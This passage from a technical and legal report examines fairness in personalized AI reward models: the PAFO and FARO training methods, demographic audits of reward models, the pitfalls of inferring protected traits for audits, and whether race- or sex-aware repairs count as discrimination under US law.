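Zhao and colleagues attribute this to imbalanced training data, in which common preferences have more examples and more consistent ones. Posterior collapse could also explain VPL's results on DSP, which are almost the same as the ordinary model's.

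### How PAFO works

PAFO, the team's remedy, has three steps. First, the developer trains a P-RLHF-style model on everyone's data, and this model serves as the majority's specialist because the majority dominates the data. Next, the developer copies the model and continues training the copy on a minority group's data alone to produce a specialist for that group.

The third step, distillation, combines the specialists into one model. For each training comparison, the specialist for that user's group acts as the teacher. Its margin, m_T, is its score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The developer trains a student model, which starts as a copy of a minority specialist, to produce a similar margin, m_S. The student's penalty is:

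α · (Bradley–Terry penalty for the real choice) + (1 − α) · CE(σ(m_T), σ(m_S))

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student gives the chosen answer the same probability as the teacher does. The group label only determines which teacher to use. The student takes as input a vector for the user and some of the user's past choices, so the finished system doesn't need anyone's group label.

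The aim is a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and none loses. PAFO achieved this relative to P-RLHF on both datasets. A claimant could point to such a method as a less discriminatory alternative.

The specialists' results also show that the minority's choices were predictable. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist alone was 86.67% accurate for the minority, but its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.47%. On DSP, the figures were 82.73% and 49.41%. PAFO kept only about a third of the specialists' gains for the minority, and a 16-point gap remained on Personal-LLM.

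Most of the improvement over the ordinary model came from P-RLHF itself, which raised minority accuracy on Personal-LLM by almost 14 points, while PAFO added fewer than five. Good personalization may therefore be the most useful thing a developer can offer people with rare tastes. PAFO's lead over the simpler method of giving minority data extra weight is uncertain on this dataset. The minority's 15 users made 20 test choices each, so the difference between 73.33% and 75.00% is five choices out of 300.

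### Rare preferences and protected groups

Zhao and colleagues define minorities as users with rare preferences, and caution that these minorities need not match demographic groups. The simulated users have no sex, race or age, so the study can't show whether the two match.

An accuracy gap between users with rare and common tastes may mostly disappear when an auditor groups users by a protected trait, even if the trait and the tastes are correlated. Suppose the careers assistant is 75% accurate for users with rare tastes and 91% accurate for the rest, and that 20% of women and 10% of men have rare tastes. Accuracy is then 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 91 = 87.8% for women and 89.4% for men. The gap is 16 points between the preference groups but only 1.6 points between the sexes, although women are twice as likely to be in the group with lower accuracy. An auditor should therefore measure both gaps and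 check who the users in that group are.

Evidence from real people is more reassuring. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports a personalized method's accuracy on PRISM for groups of users with similar personas. Accuracy averaged 65.32% over all choices and 65.21% when every group counted equally, so small groups did about as well as large ones overall. Accuracy still varied between groups, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and these groups are not demographic either.

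### Audits of shared reward models by demographic group

Several studies have compared demographic groups directly, but they used ordinary reward models, which give a response the same score for every user. In the broadest, *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine reward models on PRISM, using nine traits that its participants had reported. They turned the participants' ratings into pairs and measured how often each model ranked a pair the same way as the participant. For each trait, they then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's.

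| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Education | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Employment status | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

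Differences by ethnicity were statistically significant in all nine models, those by religion in eight and those by gender in four.

The gaps for religion probably look larger than they are. PRISM's participants belong to many religions, some with few members, so chance widens the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. One model's 10.1-point religion gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Participants also wrote their own prompts, so some groups may have asked about subjects on which preferences are harder to predict. An auditor can check this by comparing accuracy across groups on similar topics.

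In a second test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and other language models answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and compared the scores that reward models gave the answers. Answers from a non-religious perspective scored higher than those from any religious one. But these scores rate language models' impressions of groups such as Muslims and Buddhists, and may have little relation to how well the reward models serve actual members of those groups.

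*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven reward models with the answers 60 American groups gave to 493 survey questions. It converts a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and measures how close they are to a group's real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models differed widely in how well they matched people overall. On PRISM, which the paper also used, the best scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732.

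The models were more consistent about which groups they matched best. The correlation between two models' rankings of the survey groups averaged 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models best matched Southerners and people with less formal education. The rankings don't show how much better the models matched one group than another, though, and most of the data date from 2024.

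Yang also tried telling the models which group a user belonged to. This barely changed how well they matched that group, and they often did better without this information. A developer who adds "the user is a woman" to the prompt to close an accuracy gap would therefore take on the legal risk of using the user's sex for little or no benefit.

In a third study, *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) report "group unfairness" in all eight reward models they tested, but their groups are academic fields such as physics and economics rather than groups defined by protected attributes. They had each model score 2,000 expert-written abstracts per field and compared the averages. The difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring fields ranged from 9.78% to 262.89% of a model's average score.

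These percentages are weak evidence of unequal service. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so a model could score every physics abstract lower and still choose the best answer for every physicist. Dividing by the average also inflates the result for any model whose average score is near zero. An auditor should instead compare the model's accuracy across groups.

### When the auditor has to guess users' groups

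PRISM's participants stated their traits, but most companies don't know their users' race or religion, and some may not know their sex. Auditors often infer these traits from names, addresses or writing, and mistakes in those inferences distort the measured gap in accuracy between groups.

Suppose the careers assistant has 500 women and 500 men, and is 70% accurate for women and 80% accurate for men. The auditor guesses everyone's sex and gets 20% of each group wrong. The people labelled as women are then 400 women and 100 men, and the average accuracy for them is:

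0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 72%

Suppose the model is 80% accurate for men and 70% accurate for women, and 20% of the people in each labelled group actually belong to the other. Measured accuracy is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 78% for people labelled as men, and 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 72% for people labelled as women. The mislabelling makes the true gap of 10 points appear as 6.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, give the general rule:

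measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

Here α is the share of people labelled as women who are men, and β is the share of people labelled as men who are women. In the example both are 0.2, so the auditor can recover the true gap of 10 points by dividing the measured gap of 6 by 1 − α − β, which is 0.6. The margin of error must also be divided by 0.6, and detecting a gap of 6 points takes almost three times as many users as detecting one of 10.

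The two error rates can differ greatly. If the auditor's classifier labelled half of the women and 8% of the men as women, as the model in Zaman and Garimella's study did, α would be 0.14 and β 0.35. The gap of 10 points would then appear as about 5 points.

This correction assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to how well the system serves people. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where they are related. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 of 100 residents belong to group a, and nobody in a poor one, where 70 of 100 belong to group b. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group finds rates of 100% and 0%, so the 40-point gap appears to be 100 points.

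The careers assistant could have the same problem if the auditor guesses sex from phrases like "I was wondering whether" and the assistant is also less accurate for people who write that way. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men write the phrase, and the assistant is 70% accurate for users who write it and 80% accurate for the rest, whatever their sex. The true gap between women and men is then 6 points, but the gap between the guessed groups is 10. Dividing that gap by 0.6 would increase it to nearly 17.

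Chen and colleagues propose using probabilities instead of fixed labels. A user who is 80% likely to be a woman gets a weight of 0.8 in the average for women and 0.2 in the average for men. This works perfectly in one of the two examples but makes the result worse in the other.

| What accuracy depends on (hypothetical) | True gap | Gap between guessed groups | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
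| The user's sex | 10 points | 6 | 3.6 |
| The phrase used to guess sex | 6 points | 10 | 6 |

The auditor can't tell from guessed labels alone which row applies. That takes a sample of users who have stated their sex.

Both kinds of distortion occur in real data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, with typical car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. Premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for White voters. Mixing the groups through labelling errors would have reduced this gap to $1.71 by itself. But using race inferred from names and addresses instead of reported race raised the gap to $3.42, because the errors were related to where people lived.

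Error rates also vary with the method and the population, so an auditor can't reuse another study's rates. In Xin and colleagues' data, 22% of the people whom the method labelled Black were White. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) also used North Carolina voters, but its method didn't use first names and labelled people Black if their estimated probability of being Black exceeded 50%. About 47% of the people it labelled Black were White. In the paper's simulations of paired ads, errors like these hid real differences in who saw an ad, and correcting for the known error rates made them detectable again.

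Guessed labels can also make a proxy harder to find. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) considers an estimator that gives every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else a 10% probability. If 95% of the users in a segment are women, the estimated share is only 86%. A company that investigates segments above 90% would miss this one.

### Inferring a trait in order to protect it

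An audit with guessed labels infers protected attributes, which is what people may object to in the system. To find out whether the assistant serves a religious minority badly, the auditor guesses who belongs to it, and may create a record that didn't exist before. As described earlier, European data-protection law can prohibit that inference even if the guess is wrong. A product team could also be tempted to use the classifier later to set w.

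If nobody infers protected attributes, however, nobody can detect the gap. US lending regulators have accepted inferring race to check for disparate impact, but they forbid lenders to use it in decisions. Meta does something similar under its settlement with the Justice Department. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta estimates users' race from surnames and ZIP codes to measure who sees an ad, but doesn't give an individual's race to the component that adjusts delivery. The outside reviewer receives only totals for each ad, to which Meta has added noise. This protects users' privacy but makes Meta's figures harder to verify.

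An audit needs only group averages, so it doesn't require a reliable label for each person. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) notes that a method can estimate a gap between groups well without classifying individuals well, which offers a way to measure fairness while protecting privacy.

Adding deliberate noise is another option, and it suits the careers assistant well. The company could ask volunteers for their sex and have software on their own devices change one answer in five at random before sending it, so nobody at the company could be sure of any individual's answer. In the example with equal numbers of women and men, a true gap of 10 points would again appear as 6, but the auditor would know the exact error rate and could correct the result by dividing by 0.6. Random changes can't be related to how a person writes or where they live, whereas errors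 in guessed labels can be, which makes the same correction unreliable. The company would need almost three times as many volunteers as with accurate labels, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

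## Repairing a model that fails the audit

The careers assistant could fail its audit for several reasons, and a repair that fixes one may have no effect on another. If new female users start at a lower w than new male users, training the assistant to ignore the phrase "I was wondering whether" won't help them.

| Finding | Remedy | Main cost | How to check the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads a stated or guessed trait | Delete the trait and its cues | Some users lose tailoring they wanted | Repeat the matched-user test with cues the developer didn't delete |
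| New users start from their group's average | Start everyone at the same value | More early mistakes for people far from the overall average | Compare new accounts, and accuracy by group |
| The system guesses tastes from weak signs | Ask users | Users' time | See whether the replies predict later choices in every group |
| Stored guesses are wrong | Show users their profile and let them correct it | Users have to notice the mistake and act | Correct a test profile and see whether it stays corrected |
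| High-stakes advice differs without good reason | Personalize only the style | Some useful differences in advice disappear | Compare the facts and recommendations in matched answers |
| The model predicts one group's choices badly | Constrain the training | Group labels, and perhaps accuracy for others | Measure each group's accuracy on new users |

### Deleting the trait and its cues

If the assistant has a field for sex that affects w, the company should delete it first, though deletion alone rarely solves the problem. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim describes a consensus that hiding race or sex from a model doesn't prevent biased results, because other features can stand in for the trait. Removing every such feature may leave too little information to make useful predictions.

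After a company removes a cue from conversations, the auditor needs to retest the model with other cues. If the company strips first names and the auditor repeats the matched-user test with first names as the cue, the assistant will pass because the two users' conversations are now identical. It will pass even if a mention of a women's running club still changes the advice. Likewise, if the developer removes an internal signal, the new test needs cues that the developer didn't use to find it.

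Deletion can also make a model less accurate when the same signal means different things in different groups. In the earlier hypothetical figures, a wish for part-time work raised the share of users who prefer answer B by 25 percentage points among women and 40 among men. A model without information about sex has to use one figure for everybody. In the careers assistant the loss of accuracy should be small, since a user's own choices soon predict their taste better than either group's average.

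### Giving everyone the same starting point

In the earlier example of group priors, two users made the same four choices, averaging 0.52, but ended at w = 0.61 and w = 0.46 because they had started at 0.70 and 0.40. Suppose the company now starts everyone at the overall average of 0.55, which still counts as much as four choices. Both users then get:

w = (4 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.52) / 8 = 0.535

Both see answer A, and any later difference between them has to come from their own choices.

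Users whose tastes are on the other side of the threshold from the average see the wrong answer at first. Someone whose choices average 0.48 should see answer B, but has to make 11 choices before the estimate falls below 0.5. The company can shorten this delay by giving the shared starting value less weight, because tastes vary more across all users than within one group. In this example, the starting value should count as about 2.6 choices instead of four, and the same user then sees answer B after seven choices.

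Existing accounts need repair too. If the company changes the starting value only for new users, the woman at 0.46 stays there. Her own average can be recovered if the company recorded her starting value and number of choices:

(8 × 0.46 − 4 × 0.40) / 4 = 0.52

This works only if she made the four choices herself. If the assistant counted each answer she accepted as a choice, the old starting value also influenced those records, and the company should discard them.

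### Asking users and letting them correct the system

A shared starting value is a better guess, but it is still a guess, and the company can ask users directly about something as simple as ambition. The question should be about the decision ("Do you want to try for a senior role this year?"), not the user's sex. As in the earlier example, three direct questions can recover most of the accuracy lost by giving up group priors. Users who skip the questions keep the shared starting value, so the auditor should check whether one group skips them more often.

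Replies also go out of date. A user who wanted a steady job while caring for a parent may want something else two years later, so the assistant should record when it asked and occasionally ask again.

An editable profile lets users correct guesses the system has already made. Its usual weakness is that the corrections don't last. To test for this, an auditor can change "prefers steady jobs" to "wants a senior role" in a test account, then send several messages containing "I was wondering whether". If w drifts back down, the system is replacing the user's correction with an inference from the same phrasing that caused the mistake.

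A learned vector is harder to show users in a useful form, because they cannot correct a list of 20 unlabelled numbers. The company could instead offer a button that shows the answer the user would have received without a profile. Imana and colleagues suggest a similar control for advertising, which would let users turn off ranking by predicted relevance for housing, job and credit ads but keep it for entertainment and product ads.

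### Personalizing only the style of high-stakes answers

For high-stakes requests, the developer can separate what the assistant recommends from how it says it. The reward model first chooses between A and B with the same w for every user, then uses the personal information only to choose among wordings of that answer. With w fixed at 0.55, A scores 0.2 points higher than B for every user.

Giving everyone answer A stops guesses about sex from changing the recommendation, but some users would be better off with B. A less restrictive version presents both options to everyone and lets the recommendation depend on wishes the user states, but not on anything the system inferred. The auditor should still compare tone. The assistant also has to recognize which requests are high-stakes, and it may miss some because, for example, "Is it worth talking to my boss?" could be about a promotion or a broken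 printer.

### Constraining the training

None of these remedies does much for a group whose choices the model predicts badly. To help such a group, the developer has to change how the model is trained. PAFO, described earlier, does this for users with rare tastes. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit limits on the differences between groups.

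The FARO method labels every training comparison with a sensitive attribute S, which shouldn't influence the result, and an unrestricted attribute U, which may. For an educational chatbot, S might be gender and U might be age. Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the answer the person chose.

FARO offers three definitions of fairness, and a developer picks one:

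- **Demographic parity:** the average p is about the same in every group.
- **Equalized odds:** the average p is about the same in every group among comparisons the model ranks correctly, and also among those it ranks incorrectly.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** the average p is about the same in every group among people with the same U.

FARO uses the terms "demographic parity" and "counterfactual fairness" in unusual ways. Demographic parity normally requires that groups receive a favourable result equally often, for example that a bank approves the same share of men and women. In FARO the favourable result is a correct prediction, so the definition is closer to equal accuracy. Counterfactual fairness normally requires that a person's result would not change if their sex or race did, which FARO's version doesn't test.

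A model can satisfy FARO's version of equalized odds even if it predicts 90% of men's choices correctly but only 60% of women's, provided that it is equally confident for both sexes when it is right and equally confident for both when it is wrong.

Training minimizes the usual penalty for wrong predictions plus a penalty for exceeding the limit:

Bradley–Terry penalty + λ · (gap between groups − permitted gap)

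The training procedure raises λ while the gap exceeds the limit and lowers it, to zero if necessary, once the gap is within the limit. To save computation, FARO compares every other group with one reference group, so nine groups need eight comparisons instead of 36. But two groups that are each within three points of the reference can differ from each other by up to six points.

A reward model can handle demographic information in three ways. An attribute-blind model scores only the prompt and the answer. An attribute-aware model also receives S and U, either from people's own statements or from a classifier. In the third approach, which Choi and colleagues call self-critiquing, a language model infers S and U from the prompt and the reward model uses those guesses. If the audit concerns inferred attributes, this third approach recreates the problem. The blind model is safer, although the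 developer still needs group labels during training to calculate the gap.

Other repairs also require the company to guess users' protected attributes. In *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (Xin, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models play several characters, such as an anthropologist and a sociologist, who each guess a user's sensitive attributes from past behaviour. The system uses the guesses to split the user's vector into a part that carries those attributes and a part that doesn't, and recommends from the second part. The recommendations may be fairer, but the company has made several guesses about each user's sex or age.

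### FARO's guarantees and results

Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained reward model can exceed the permitted gap. The excess comes from imperfect optimization, too few rounds of training, and too little data from the smallest group. More computation reduces the first two. The third shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so halving it takes four times as many.

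The proof assumes that the training problem is convex, meaning roughly that training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Training problems for neural networks generally aren't convex, so the guarantee is at best a guide for real reward models.

The limit also applies to average probabilities, which can be equal for two groups even when accuracy differs greatly. Suppose p is 0.6 for every woman's comparison, while for men it is 0.9 half of the time and 0.3 the other half. The average is 0.6 for both, yet the model ranks all of the women's comparisons correctly and only half of the men's. Choi and colleagues say that limiting the gap in probabilities also limits the gap in correct rankings, but it doesn't in this example, so an auditor should measure accuracy directly.

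A second result is that training with a FARO reward produces an assistant at least as fair as training with an ordinary reward would, apart from a small margin. The proof assumes, without showing why, that a smaller gap in the reward always means a smaller gap in the assistant's behaviour. Under a related bound, training can increase the assistant's original gap by at most √(2 · KL), where KL measures how far training has moved the assistant. Once KL reaches 0.5, the bound is 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. The third result is that some settings offer the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but it doesn't establish how good those trade-offs are.

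The experiments are more encouraging. Choi and colleagues trained FARO reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". The table shows the bias score on those questions, and a score of zero means no tendency to choose the stereotyped answer.

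| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and the change in accuracy ranged from −1.9 to +4.4 percentage points. In another test, the reward model picked the best of ten drafts about people from various groups, and the drafts it chose were less toxic.

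However, the comparison is with the original language models, not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so some of the improvement may have come from learning PRISM's preferences rather than from the fairness constraint. Also, BBQ measures stereotypes about the people in a question, so a model could do well on it and still serve female users worse than male users.

### Which definition suits a personalized model

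A personalized reward model is supposed to adapt to users' tastes, so the developer needs a definition of fairness that allows this without allowing unequal treatment. FARO's definitions are too permissive. Suppose again that 60% of women and 40% of men prefer answer B, and consider three hypothetical assistants. The first receives only the user's sex. The second predicts each user's taste perfectly from their own choices. The third predicts everyone's taste just as well, but has to show answer A to half of each sex.

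| Hypothetical assistant | Women and men who see A | Women and men who see the answer they prefer | Women and men who see A, among those who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only sex | 0% and 100% | 60% and 60% | 0% and 100% |
| Uses each user's own choices | 40% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Must show A equally often | 50% and 50% | 90% and 90% | 100% and 83% |

The first assistant is a clear case of disparate treatment, yet it satisfies FARO's demographic parity and equalized odds. It is equally accurate and equally confident for women and men. It also satisfies counterfactual fairness if tastes don't vary with U. It would fail the usual kind of demographic parity, but so would the second assistant. To meet that criterion, the developer would have to build the third, which gives a tenth of users the wrong answer.

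The best fit is equalized odds in its usual sense, applied to the answer a user prefers. Among users who prefer A, women and men should be equally likely to be shown A, and the same should hold for B among users who prefer B. Only the second assistant passes. This test requires choices that users made after seeing both answers, and someone has to sort the answers into kinds such as "bold" and "cautious". The developer should still run matched-user tests, because a model could meet this standard on average while using sex in ways that cancel out.

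### What happened when Meta repaired its ad delivery

No company appears to have published an outside evaluation of a repaired personalized reward model. The nearest case is the system Meta built to balance the audiences of housing ads under the settlement described earlier. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026, and that an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, would check Meta's compliance.

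Meta ranks competing ads by a total value:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality

The repair changes the bid without changing the personalized prediction. If an ad is reaching too few women, the system can raise the bid for users whose profiles suggest that showing them the ad would reduce the imbalance.

Imana and colleagues found weaknesses in what the settlement measures. It counts impressions, the number of times Meta shows an ad, rather than the number of people who see it. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also treat all ads alike, however many impressions they get. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected.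 The researchers don't claim that Meta did this.

They then ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system on for one ad in each pair and off for the other. They switched it on by labelling ads for things like golf or hair products as housing ads. In the race tests, all 18 ads run without the system missed the audience's expected racial mix by more than 10%, while all 18 run with it were within 10%, and 15 of those were within 5%. This comparison is somewhat circular, because they had to estimate the expected mix from the ads that ran with the system on.

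With the system on, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. The hair-product ad normally reached more Black users and more women. In four of its six tests, the repair made the audience more balanced but reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared, an outcome called levelling down.

Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, where it seemed to have much less effect. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black with the system off, 43–44% when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit.

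The higher costs were avoidable. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and ran a separate campaign for each. In most tests, the separate campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person.

Levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-served group worse off, is harder to justify for a careers assistant than for an ad platform. Because advertisers have limited budgets, showing an ad to more women can mean showing it to fewer men, but a careers assistant can give women better advice without giving men worse advice.

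### Whether a repair that uses race or sex is discrimination

Splitting the budget worked well, but it sorts people by race and sex to treat them fairly. In the United States, there is a serious dispute about whether repairs like this are themselves disparate treatment.

In April 2026 the federal government joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). The Justice Department argues that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's reasoning that developers could comply only if they "expressly use demographic characteristics" when building their models.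 On this view, a company that trains with FARO to avoid harming women may be discriminating against men.

Some scholars who support such repairs accept part of this premise. Kim reports that Jason Bent treats a race-aware fairness constraint as disparate treatment under Title VII, and that Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang think such techniques probably violate equal protection unless a government can justify them. All three try to defend the repairs as affirmative action. That defence is demanding, since under Title VII an employer has to show, among other things, that its plan addresses a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs and doesn't unnecessarily harm other workers.

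Kim argues that many of these repairs need no special defence because they don't discriminate against anyone. Courts have long let employers consider race when designing a process, as long as they don't make decisions about individuals because of race. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool, and a man who lost the job to a woman sued. The court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people was not a legal injury.

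The main precedent against Kim's view is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost everyone due for promotion was white. The Supreme Court called this disparate treatment. Kim reads the ruling narrowly, as protecting people who had already studied for and taken the exam. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. A company that retrains a reward model for future users is more like an employer designing its next exam.

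Kim also argues that there is no correct model for a repair to depart from. Developers choose the data, the target and the method, and even a different random sample of training data can change the result for some people. A man who gets worse advice from the repaired model therefore can't easily show that he would have got better advice otherwise.

This doesn't make every repair lawful. Kim sorts them roughly as follows:

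| Repair | Kim's view | Example in the careers assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting biased or missing data | Lawful | Collecting more comparisons from older users |
| Choosing a better target | Lawful | Predicting what users choose after seeing both answers, not what they accept |
| Using the trait in training only | Depends on how and why | Training a blind reward model with FARO |
| Using the trait when the model makes a prediction | Sometimes lawful | Letting a wish for part-time work count differently for women and men |
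| Adjusting scores to get proportional results | Probably unlawful | Adding 0.1 to every woman's w so that both sexes see A equally often |

The argument is strongest for the first two rows, where the repair doesn't classify any individual user, and weaker for the fourth. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court suggested changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Kim replies that this test suits human decision-makers, and that an algorithm should be compared with the model its developers would otherwise have built. But an auditor can easily change the user's sex in a personalized reward model and score the same answers again. If the advice changes, a court may well find that more persuasive than a debate about hypothetical models, especially after *Manhart* and *Johnson Controls*.

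The law has also become less permissive since Kim wrote. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions, which it had allowed in some of the cases she cites. The July 2025 memorandum on proxies, described earlier, goes further and objects even to neutral criteria chosen to help a particular group. Neither the ruling nor the memorandum settles whether a company may measure a disparity and fix its cause. Still, a cautious developer should begin with repairs that work the same way for everyone, such as a shared starting value and direct questions.

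The company's reasons also matter, so it should write them down. If its records show that it reduced the influence of "I was wondering whether" because the phrase affected the advice far more than users' preferences justified, it was correcting an error, and Kim's argument fits well. If the records show that the company kept deleting features until women and men saw answer A equally often, a court could reasonably conclude that it was aiming for a quota.
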